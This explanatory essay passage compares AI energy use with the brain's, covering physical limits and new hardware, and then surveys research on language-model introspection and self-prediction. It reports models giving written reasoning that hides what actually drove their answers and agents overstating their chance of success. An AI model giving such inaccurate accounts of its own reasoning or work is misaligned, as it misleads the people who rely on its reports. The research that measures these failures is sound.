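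AI agents produce many such prompts. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts triggered about 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. New output made up 0.4% of these tokens, and about 96% were earlier context that the model reread at each step from a stored copy of its previous calculations.

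The token counts come from logs, but Anthropic doesn't publish energy per token, so Hausfather estimated it. He assumed that rereading a stored token takes 10% of the energy of processing a new one, the same ratio as their prices, and calculated that the agents used 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh) over eight weeks. Other assumptions gave totals from 70 to 330 kWh. His brain would have used 27 kWh in that time, so at the central estimate the agents used about six times as much. Whether that was efficient depends on how long the work would have taken him without them, which he did not measure.

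*Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) also worked from token counts and, according to Skeptical Science, estimated 41 Wh for a median Claude Code session. Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh because it involved about 17 times as many tokens. Outside estimates for current models also show that agent tasks use far more energy than chats. VTC News' *Chatbot AI nào phát thải lớn nhất?* (2026) reports Sustainable AI Group estimates of 2.8 Wh for an ordinary chat with Claude Fable 5 and 76.2 Wh for a multi-step task lasting one to two hours. For the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimates were 0.08 and 5.29 Wh.

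The table converts these figures into the time a 20-watt brain could run on the same energy.

| Task | Energy | Brain time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer from Llama 3.1 70B, chips only | 0.04 Wh | 7 seconds | Oviedo and colleagues |
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | Elsworth and colleagues |
| Ordinary chat with Claude Fable 5 (estimate) | 2.8 Wh | 8 minutes | VTC News |
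| DeepSeek-R1 answer of about 11,000 tokens, chips only | 7.45 Wh | 22 minutes | Oviedo and colleagues |
| Median Claude Code session, Couch (estimate) | 41 Wh | 2 hours | Skeptical Science |
| Multi-step task with Claude Fable 5 (estimate) | 76.2 Wh | 4 hours | VTC News |
| Median Claude Code session, Hausfather (estimate) | 600 Wh | 30 hours | Skeptical Science |

A model that uses as much energy on a task as a brain uses in four hours is more energy-efficient than a person if the task would have taken the person a day. It is less efficient if the person could have finished in an hour, or has to spend three hours checking the result.

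### Why total use keeps rising

Total energy use is the energy per token multiplied by the tokens per task and the number of tasks. Energy per token has fallen very quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. Better models accounted for a factor of 23 and better use of the machines for most of the rest.

Growth in the other two can outweigh such savings. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a service answering a billion ordinary queries a day uses 0.7 GWh daily, and that this rises to 1.7 GWh if a tenth of those queries become long reasoning tasks. They estimate that improvements already close to deployment would bring it down to 0.8 GWh, which is still above the original figure even before the number of queries grows.

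The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If both figures applied to the same mix of tasks, the amount of work would have grown about 15-fold. The large providers reported only about three times as many users, so the rest of the growth would have to come from heavier use per person and from AI that runs without anyone typing a prompt.

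Ritchie calculates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that ten billion text queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use 3.65 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. That is about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025, according to the IEA. Published figures for training the largest models are below 1 TWh each. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation for the rest is AI built into other services, such as search summaries, advertising, translation and content moderation, but companies do not publish a breakdown.

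In the Jevons paradox, greater efficiency increases the total use of a resource. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worthwhile in new industries. Litowitz and colleagues argue that cheap tokens have the same effect on AI's energy use. Hausfather's work would have taken about 950 kWh on hardware from 2020, and he might well not have done it if it had needed that much energy. But models also became much more capable over the same years, which would have raised demand even at constant efficiency. The figures show that efficiency savings have not reduced total use so far, but they don't show how much of the growth the savings caused.

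Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train frontier models has been doubling every year, while chips have become about 40% more efficient each year. Developers have used these efficiency gains to train larger models, increasing the computing speed behind each run about 2.8-fold a year. If the trend continues, Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, as much as 200 to 800 million brains.

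The world's human brains together use about 1,400 TWh a year. AI-focused data centres used about 11% as much in 2025, and the IEA expects their consumption to triple by 2030. Over the same period, it expects the consumption of all data centres to rise from 485 TWh to about 950 TWh, or 3% of the world's electricity. It thinks much faster growth by 2030 is less likely because grid connections, power equipment and advanced chips are in short supply.

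## What sets the lowest possible energy cost of computing?

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase information, which is one part of computing. It applies however much engineers improve models and chips. The physicist Rolf Landauer calculated it in 1961.

Suppose a memory cell is a tiny box containing one gas molecule. The molecule means 0 in the left half and 1 in the right half. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule in the left half, wherever it was before. One way is to remove the partition and slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule exerts a pressure of k_BT/V, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and V is the volume. Halving the volume from V₀ therefore takes

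W = ∫ (k_BT/V) dV from V₀/2 to V₀ = k_BT ln 2

Erasing a bit reduces a memory cell's possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy by k_B ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy, so any device at temperature T must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat for each bit it erases. At 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

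### Computing without erasing

The limit applies to losing information, not to arithmetic as such. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so a machine that keeps only the output loses information. An XOR gate that also keeps one of its inputs loses nothing, because running it again restores the original bits. Takahashi and Hayashi (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026) use such gates to copy data into memory cells that start at 0, producing as little heat as one likes. But the less heat the copying produces, the longer it takes. The cells must also be set to 0 beforehand, so a machine that reuses its memory for years has to keep erasing it.

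*Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) describes another way to avoid the energy loss, using a network whose layers act like springs, each pulling the next towards its correct values. The network has only one resting position for each input, unlike a digital bit, which must be able to rest in either of two states. If the input changes slowly enough, the network slides to its new position and wastes no energy. At the fastest usable speed, it wastes about k_BT for each number in the widest layer. Learning always uses energy, because writing each weight takes a few k_BT, however slowly it happens.

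*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) derives a minimum power for intelligent systems by assuming that performance cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the number of irreversible operations. Perrier justifies this by arguing that planning merges possible futures and overwrites memory. That describes most real machines, but the limit on performance is an assumption about intelligence that does not follow from Landauer's result.

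### One token, several minimums

Litowitz and colleagues calculate that current hardware uses about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the minimum energy per token. They divide the 1.8 joules used per token by the minimum energy needed to erase 12 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, and only 3 to 5 on average in English, because the text is partly predictable. Their calculation therefore counts only the information in the output and leaves out the roughly 10¹² operations the network performs to choose the token.

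Tkachenko's figures for a model with 65 billion weights show how much the energy estimate depends on what is counted. The model performs two operations per weight for each token, and each token takes about 1 joule on current hardware.

| What the minimum counts | Minimum energy per token | Current use as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 bits of output | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 16 erased bits for each of 130 billion operations | 6 × 10⁻⁹ J | 2 × 10⁸ |
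| An ideal physical network at its fastest usable speed | about 10⁻¹⁴ J | 10¹⁴ |
| The same network, run infinitely slowly | 0 | no finite ratio |

The second row is the fairest comparison for an ordinary digital chip, although 16 bits is a convention and a real multiplier discards many more bits inside its circuits. The third row leaves out attention and the energy needed to convert signals, control the device and store the weights.

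### How close is the brain to the limit?

Operations per joule is a common measure for chips and brains. Unless noted, the figures below come from Sharma (2026), *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*.

| System | Operations per joule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan supercomputer, 64-bit numbers | 5.9 × 10¹⁰ | Measured |
| Nvidia B200, 16-bit | 4 × 10¹² | Manufacturer's peak |
| Nvidia B200, 4-bit | 4 × 10¹³ | Manufacturer's peak |
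| Analogue flash-memory chip, 8-bit inputs and roughly 3-bit weights (Narayanan and colleagues) | 4.2 × 10¹² | Measured |
| Human brain | 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ | Estimate |
| Landauer limit, in single-bit erasures | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | Physics |

For real AI work, Sharma uses a figure of 10¹² operations per joule. If each operation erases 16 bits, a chip with that efficiency uses about 20 million times the minimum energy.

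Estimates of how close the brain comes to the limit vary far more. Sharma assumes 10¹⁶ operations a second, from published estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and places the brain about six orders of magnitude from the limit. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, place it 1.26 times above the limit.

Three choices explain nearly all of this difference. Ma and Guo assume 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, 624 times as many as Sharma. Their minimum of 2.37 watts corresponds to 128 erased bits per operation at body temperature, whereas Sharma counts one bit per operation. Ma and Guo also count only the 3 watts that an earlier study attributed to computing and communication, not the brain's full 20. Together, these choices change the ratio by a factor of about 530,000.

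Ma and Guo's highest estimate, 6.24 × 10¹⁸, comes from a theoretical model of how spheres of neurons might store information. Their other method gives 1.72 × 10¹⁸, which would put the brain's energy use at 4.6 times the limit. They take the higher estimate's closeness to the limit as support for their model, but any estimate below about 8 × 10¹⁸ would also be consistent with the limit. Nobody has settled what counts as one operation in a brain, so neither estimate shows how much more efficient the brain could be.

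### Where a chip spends energy and a brain saves it

An ordinary chip represents a 1 by charging a wire and a 0 by draining it. A wire with capacitance C at voltage V stores ½CV² of energy, which turns into heat when the chip drains it. For 1 femtofarad and 0.7 volts, that is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or about 85,000 times the Landauer limit. Litowitz and colleagues put the energy of each switch at 10³ to 10⁶ times the limit.

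Lower voltages save energy but bring signals closer to thermal noise. Noise alone would still allow signals far smaller than today's. With an energy barrier of 40 k_BT, about 58 times the Landauer limit, the chance that noise flips a bit is only about 4 in 10¹⁸ per attempt. But transistors leak and vary too much to work reliably near that level.

Precision multiplies the switching. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 256 one-bit products, while two 4-bit numbers need only 16.

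Moving data often takes more energy than the arithmetic. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) uses a round figure of 1 picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) for multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total. At that rate, one pass through 65 billion weights takes 0.065 joules of arithmetic. If reading a bit from the memory beside the chip takes 4 picojoules, a typical figure, fetching the same weights at 16 bits each takes about 4 joules. Fetching uses as little energy per user as the arithmetic only when about 64 users share each fetch.

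The brain avoids much of this energy use. A synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, so the brain has no separate store of weights to read. Neurons use energy roughly in proportion to their firing rate, and they fire rarely. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* puts the rate in the cortex at about 0.1 spikes a second. The brain also tolerates noise. Up to 90% of the spikes that reach a synapse can fail to release any neurotransmitter, whereas a digital chip uses energy to prevent a 1 from turning into a 0.

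The brain may save energy more by firing sparsely than by using less energy per operation. With 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 spikes a second, the cortex handles about 10¹⁴ signals a second, which is below even the lowest estimate Sharma cites. At 20 watts, each signal uses 0.2 picojoules, only five times less than the chip's multiply-and-add.

### Lower precision and analogue memory

Engineers already use lower precision to run large language models. On Nvidia's B200 chip, going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers raises the rated operations per joule tenfold. *Position* (2026) gives 3 to 4 joules per token for models with about 65 billion weights. It projects 0.35 joules with 4-bit weights and a more efficient form of attention, but nobody has measured this. The savings from lower precision will run out, because 4 bits can be halved only twice more. Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, is rated at 2.5 × 10¹³ operations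 per joule at 4 bits, less than the older B200. Nvidia claims Rubin's gains come from faster memory and faster connections between chips.

Analogue in-memory computing removes the need to fetch weights. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance. When the chip applies a voltage to a cell, the current through it equals the voltage times the conductance. The currents from all the cells in a column add up on one wire. For two cells with conductances of 2 and 3 and voltages of 1 and 4, the wire carries 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 14 units of current. A converter turns this current back into a digital number.

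*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip from IBM and Micron that does this in flash memory, with 16 conductance levels per cell. The chip ran the weight layers of an image classifier with 11 million weights, and software did the rest. Accuracy fell from 96.39% to 95.96% on a test with 10 kinds of image, and from 79.8% to 76.57% on one with 100. Other analogue chips have reached about 20 trillion operations per joule in measurements, but the most efficient of them held only about 64,000 weights.

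The chip's advance is its capacity of 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, over ten times that of the densest earlier chip it was compared with. At that density, a model with 7 billion weights would need roughly 1,400 square millimetres, less than the area of two of the largest chips that factories normally make.

At the measured efficiency, the weight arithmetic for one token of such a model would take about 3.3 millijoules. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) estimates 0.3 millijoules for a similar device, but leaves out the converters. Both figures are far below the 0.36 joules per token at the low end of Litowitz and colleagues' range, but neither covers attention between tokens, whose keys and values change constantly and so suit fixed memory cells poorly. Nobody has yet shown that a large language model keeps its accuracy on such a chip.

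### Spikes, noise and reversible circuits

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout or its use of spikes. In a spiking chip, a circuit uses energy mainly when a signal arrives. Perrier argues that this should give lower overheads than a graphics chip, but assumes the saving rather than measuring it. Part of the difficulty, according to The Transmitter, is that researchers do not yet understand how to build networks that compute well with sparse spikes.

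IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip without spikes, copies only the brain's layout, keeping its weights beside its arithmetic circuits. In 2024 IBM reported that 16 of these chips ran a language model of modest but useful size, with 3 billion weights, at about 28,000 tokens a second on 672 watts, which works out to 0.024 joules per token.

Thermodynamic computers use random thermal fluctuations instead of suppressing them. Each basic unit flips between states at random with probabilities that the user sets, so a group of units settles into producing samples from a chosen distribution. This suits programs that generate images or text by sampling. Tkachenko cites one design, built only from transistors, that uses about 2 femtojoules per update, a five-hundredth of the energy of a digital multiply-and-add. Tkachenko also cites a working analogue processor with eight cells.

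Claims of larger savings come from calculations. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites simulations in which such hardware uses between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of a graphics chip's energy. Its own demonstrations ran in software. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* estimates a more than ten-million-fold energy saving for recognising handwritten digits. This estimate assumes the connections between units need no energy during use, as in existing devices with fixed connections.

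Reversible computing recovers the charge that ordinary circuits throw away. Charging a wire slowly turns less energy into heat in the wire's resistance, and doubling the charging time roughly halves the loss. The circuit can later return the charge to the power supply, but only if it still has a record of which wires are charged. If it has erased that record, it loses the full switching energy, which is more than the Landauer minimum.

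*RENESIS* (2026) describes software that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones. The converted circuits need extra wires and extra steps to undo intermediate results, and they run slower roughly in proportion to the energy they save. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) applies the same principle to neural networks in silicon. Slow circuits suit work that can run on many chips in parallel, but the extra chips cost money. Running a language model on reversible hardware remains a proposal.

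### Must low power rule out exact copies?

The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that digital computers use energy and need precise manufacturing so that the same model can run on any machine. A learning system could run on very little power by using the quirks of its own analogue circuits, but its weights would then work only on that piece of hardware. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the machine. The system could pass on its knowledge only by having another machine learn to imitate its answers, which is slow.

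Exact copies also help digital models learn, because thousands of copies can train on different data and average their weight changes. If one copy's training raises a weight by 0.2 and another's raises it by 0.4, both can raise it by 0.3. This works because the weight does the same job in each copy, which may not be true on two analogue chips with different quirks. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) makes a similar argument and attributes the quirks to small manufacturing variations.

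The Landauer limit does not force this trade-off. Writing one exact copy of 65 billion 16-bit weights takes at least about 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules, even if the machine must erase every cell first. Digital signals use far more energy than that because of how present transistors work. The NorthPole chip has a layout like the brain's and can still run exact copies of a model.

Analogue chips can share a model too, if engineers accept small errors. Narayanan and colleagues took the image classifier they tested from software and wrote it into the flash cells one at a time. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual method of writing a weight, reading it back and correcting it, so the copy can be no more accurate than the reading. In *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (2026),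 half of the connections copied from simulation to hardware had a mean squared error of at most 1.58 × 10⁻⁶. Conductances can also drift after writing, but the exact model is still stored as a digital file.

The trade-off is a matter of degree. A chip that only runs a model can stay close to the digital original, but it needs converters and careful writing of the weights, and it loses some accuracy. Hinton's argument is much stronger for a chip that learns from its own experience through its own quirks, because there is no digital original. Engineers could read out its weights, but they would not capture the quirks that the weights had adapted to. Tkachenko also notes that a network that learns by physical relaxation has no equivalent of easy copying. Hinton adds that backpropagation, the method that digital computers use to train networks, scales much better than any learning procedure yet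 found for analogue hardware.

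## Can language models know their own states and abilities?

Engineers can read every weight of a digital model and copy it exactly, but the model has no such view of itself. A forward pass applies the weights without listing them, much as people think without being able to inspect their synapses. A model can still have a self-model, or internal picture of itself. If it reliably turned down tasks it would fail, its self-model would be useful, even if it had only memorised its own test results. Introspection is narrower and means reporting on one's own states or behaviour through access that an outside observer lacks.

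A language model's answers about itself are weak evidence of self-knowledge, because its training text is full of people describing their own thoughts. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote the poem. Gemini described a process that began with brainstorming and ended with reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They conclude that the model was most likely imitating human writers.

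An explanation can also sound sensible while leaving out what produced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, but their written reasoning justified the answer on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked for its method, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

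### When does a self-report count?

Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Their positive example is a model estimating its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. A model can't learn this setting in training, because users can change it for every conversation. At a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro described its recent answers as consistent and not very creative, and correctly estimated that the setting was low. At a high temperature, its estimate was wrong.

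Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection should be defined more strictly. They require it to be more reliable than any method that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A person who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept can correctly report a fever, but this isn't introspection under their definition, because anyone else who sees the reading can do the same.

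In one study, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature setting was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged the temperature used for their own sentences no more accurately than that used for other models' sentences, and did no better than guessing on either.

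The stricter definition suits the practical purpose better. People want to use model introspection to learn things that would otherwise take laborious analysis of the network, and a report that anyone could work out from the text doesn't help with that.

### Can a model predict itself better than a rival can?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by comparing how well two models could predict Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour. They trained Llama on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, such as what the second character of its answer to a given prompt would be, and then trained GPT-4o on the same record of Llama's behaviour. Both models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and were tested on types of prompt that had not appeared in training.

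Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If GPT-4o had only been recalling stored facts about itself, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

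Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. When asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it may arrive at "Fuji" in one layer and extract the "u" in a later one. This is the same kind of two-step retrieval as finding the birthplace of a singer's mother. It would explain why the models could not predict the length of a response or the main character of a story they would write, since a long answer takes hundreds of forward passes. Llama also lost its advantage over GPT-4o when the task was to predict whether Llama would give in to a user's hints or doubts. Llama got 74.5% of these right and GPT-4o 76.5%.

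Without the special training, the models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, also found no privileged access in 21 open models that had no such training. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they recorded which sentence the model gave the higher probability and which one it chose when asked. If a model had privileged access to its own knowledge, its choices should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-twin that started training from different random weights. The models' choices did not match their own probabilities better, and a second experiment on predicting words gave the same result.

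Comparing a model with its twin is a much stricter test of self-knowledge than comparing it with a model from another company. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so part of the gap that Binder and colleagues measured may reflect how hard it is for one model to imitate another. But the training in that study may also have taught the models to use access to their own states that untrained models have but don't use. Giving the same training to a model and its twin would help to separate these explanations.

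Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, returned to models without special training. Their test, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

| What the model has to do | Scores across models |
|---|---|
| Name a given word, from the first to the tenth, of the answer it would write | 38–60% |
| Predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after written reasoning | 54–70% |
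| Identify which of five similar questions led to one of its answers | 36–61% |
| Write ten indirect clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word | 91–99% |

On average, the models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). Nearly every model passes the clue task, so it provides little evidence. The ethical dilemmas are more informative. In them, GPT-5.2 forecast what it would choose after long reasoning, and this forecast was closer to its eventual choice than its immediate choice was.

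To explain this, Naphade and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B twice on the same dilemma, asking it once to decide and once to predict its later decision. In layer 60, the model spread its attention over more of the prompt when predicting. Copying this attention pattern into the decision run reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. They call the mechanism attention diffusion and conjecture that it leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would.

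Attention diffusion explains only a quarter of the difference, and it may not involve introspection. A model that reads the dilemma more carefully will come closer to its considered choice even if it represents nothing about itself.

### Adding a pattern to a model's activity

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided the problem of clues in the text by changing a model's internal state directly. The experiment in Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, works as follows:

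1. Record the numbers that pass between two layers when the model reads "Tell me about bread". Subtract the average of the same numbers for prompts about other words. The result is a pattern that stands for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its activity, and will do so on some trials but not others.
3. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, multiply the pattern by a chosen strength and add it at the same layer. If the activity were (0.2, 1.0) and the pattern (0.5, −0.1), a strength of 2 would give (1.2, 0.8).
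4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.

A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injection before it writes the word, and then names the word correctly. Otherwise the model could notice that it had started writing about bread and infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. The same patterns did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it more likely to agree. The model often failed to report weak injections, while very strong ones took over its answer or made it incoherent. When the researchers left out the explanation and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

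In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's earlier reply, where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model described the word as an accident. When they also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that word, it tended to accept the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's account depended on its earlier internal state, which a reader of the conversation could not see.

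Researchers have since repeated the detection experiment on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines Google's Gemma 3 27B most closely, including a version from which the researchers removed the internal direction that makes the model refuse requests.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
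|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4–54%, depending on the layer | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4–32%, depending on the layer | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with refusal removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

Models detect an injected concept much more often than they identify it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model detects something unusual, without access to what it is, and then fills in a likely word.

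Some of the detections may only reflect a tendency to say yes. At one of the best settings, Qwen also reported the feeling of having hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections more often than it did either of these things, so a real effect remained at that setting. At many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

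*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma produces the answer. Some internal features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no". Before post-training, Gemma answered "yes" about 40% of the time, with or without an injection. In another open model, the ability to distinguish these two cases first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

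Post-training may also hide part of the ability, as the higher detection rate without refusal suggests. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in the middle layers of open models, but these signs faded before the output. The prompt also mattered greatly. Extra information about introspection lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-weight Llama from 75.2% to 37.9%, but raised that of a Qwen model.

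### What does detecting an injection prove?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for strong introspection. The answer must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input, and it must come from a representation about those states. A program that printed "my activity has changed" whenever certain numbers grew too large would detect injections reliably and meet the first condition, but not the second, because it would not represent anything about itself.

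Some earlier experiments do not meet even the first condition. In one, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by a model's internal activity, then asked the model to predict each sentence's group from examples. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the model.

Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, so researchers tested what the models were detecting. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection in these trials. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated text from an injection. The models seem to react to anything unusual, whether it comes from the prompt or from inside the model.

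An injection also leaves traces that are easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal activity of OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights, on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They also trained a simple classifier to find the sentence from the model's activity. Early in pretraining, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance (11.1%). By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time. The classifier scored 37.2% even on a network with random weights.

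A model can therefore learn to report a disturbance without any general ability to examine its own computation. The result is still not trivial, because the model has to connect the trace left by the disturbance to a question in words, which took most of pretraining to learn. But ordinary use involves no injected patterns, and the experiments don't show whether a model could report the real causes of an ordinary answer, which is what people hoping for trustworthy self-explanations most need to know.

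### Do models know what they can do?

An agent deciding whether to start a task needs to estimate its chance of success. Its forecasts are badly calibrated if, for example, only 35% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance succeed. They discriminate badly if the tasks that succeed get no higher forecasts than those that fail. An agent that solves 35% of tasks and forecasts 35% for every one is well calibrated but can't tell which ones to attempt.

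Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident on short programming tasks, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. They also offered the models nine contracts in a row. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and accepted only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its choices and roughly broke even. The models' decisions made sense given their forecasts, so inaccurate forecasts reduced their profits.

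Models' estimates of their own success are less accurate on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 demanding software tasks and had another copy of the same model estimate the probability of success. The last three columns show how often a solved task would get a higher estimate than an unsolved one, where 0.5 is chance.

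| Model | Average forecast after the attempt | Tasks solved | Discrimination before the attempt | After the attempt | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished work did not improve the forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer, though with only 100 tasks, the differences in how well forecasts separated solved from unsolved tasks could be due to chance. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, it lowered the estimates for solved and unsolved tasks almost equally, so it did not help tell them apart. A standard statistical correction calibrated that model's forecasts much better than the bug search did.

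The newest figures, from *Blind Spots* (2026), show the same weakness. Models forecast their success on tasks done by typing commands into a computer, before taking any action. The average forecast exceeded the real success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for the smaller Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points because the models' forecasts fell by less than their success rates. All three studies predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they can't show whether the strongest current models still overestimate themselves this much.

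A model may not need introspection to forecast whether it will succeed at a task. An outsider with a record of its past attempts could make similar forecasts, and might make better ones. The source of a forecast hardly matters for an agent if the forecast is good. Calibration is an engineering gap, because developers can score forecasts against results and train the model to reduce the difference. Discrimination is harder to improve, because it depends on recognising what makes a particular task difficult.

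### Does logic limit self-knowledge?

One argument for a limit in principle is that no finite system can hold a full running copy of itself with memory to spare. A machine with N bits of memory can be in 2ᴺ different states. A copy inside it that could take on every one of those states would need all N bits, leaving none for anything that uses the copy.

Another argument is that no system can always predict itself if it is free to do the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a program could always work out its next yes-or-no answer before giving it. A programmer could then add an instruction to give the opposite answer, and the prediction would be wrong. Both arguments apply to every computer and to people, so neither is evidence of a special weakness in language models.

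They also rule out less than they seem to. A program can contain a complete description of itself, as this instruction shows:

*Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows the instruction writes it out again in full. The part in quotation marks is used twice, once as an instruction to copy and once as text to quote, so the description does not need to contain another description of itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own code this way a quine.

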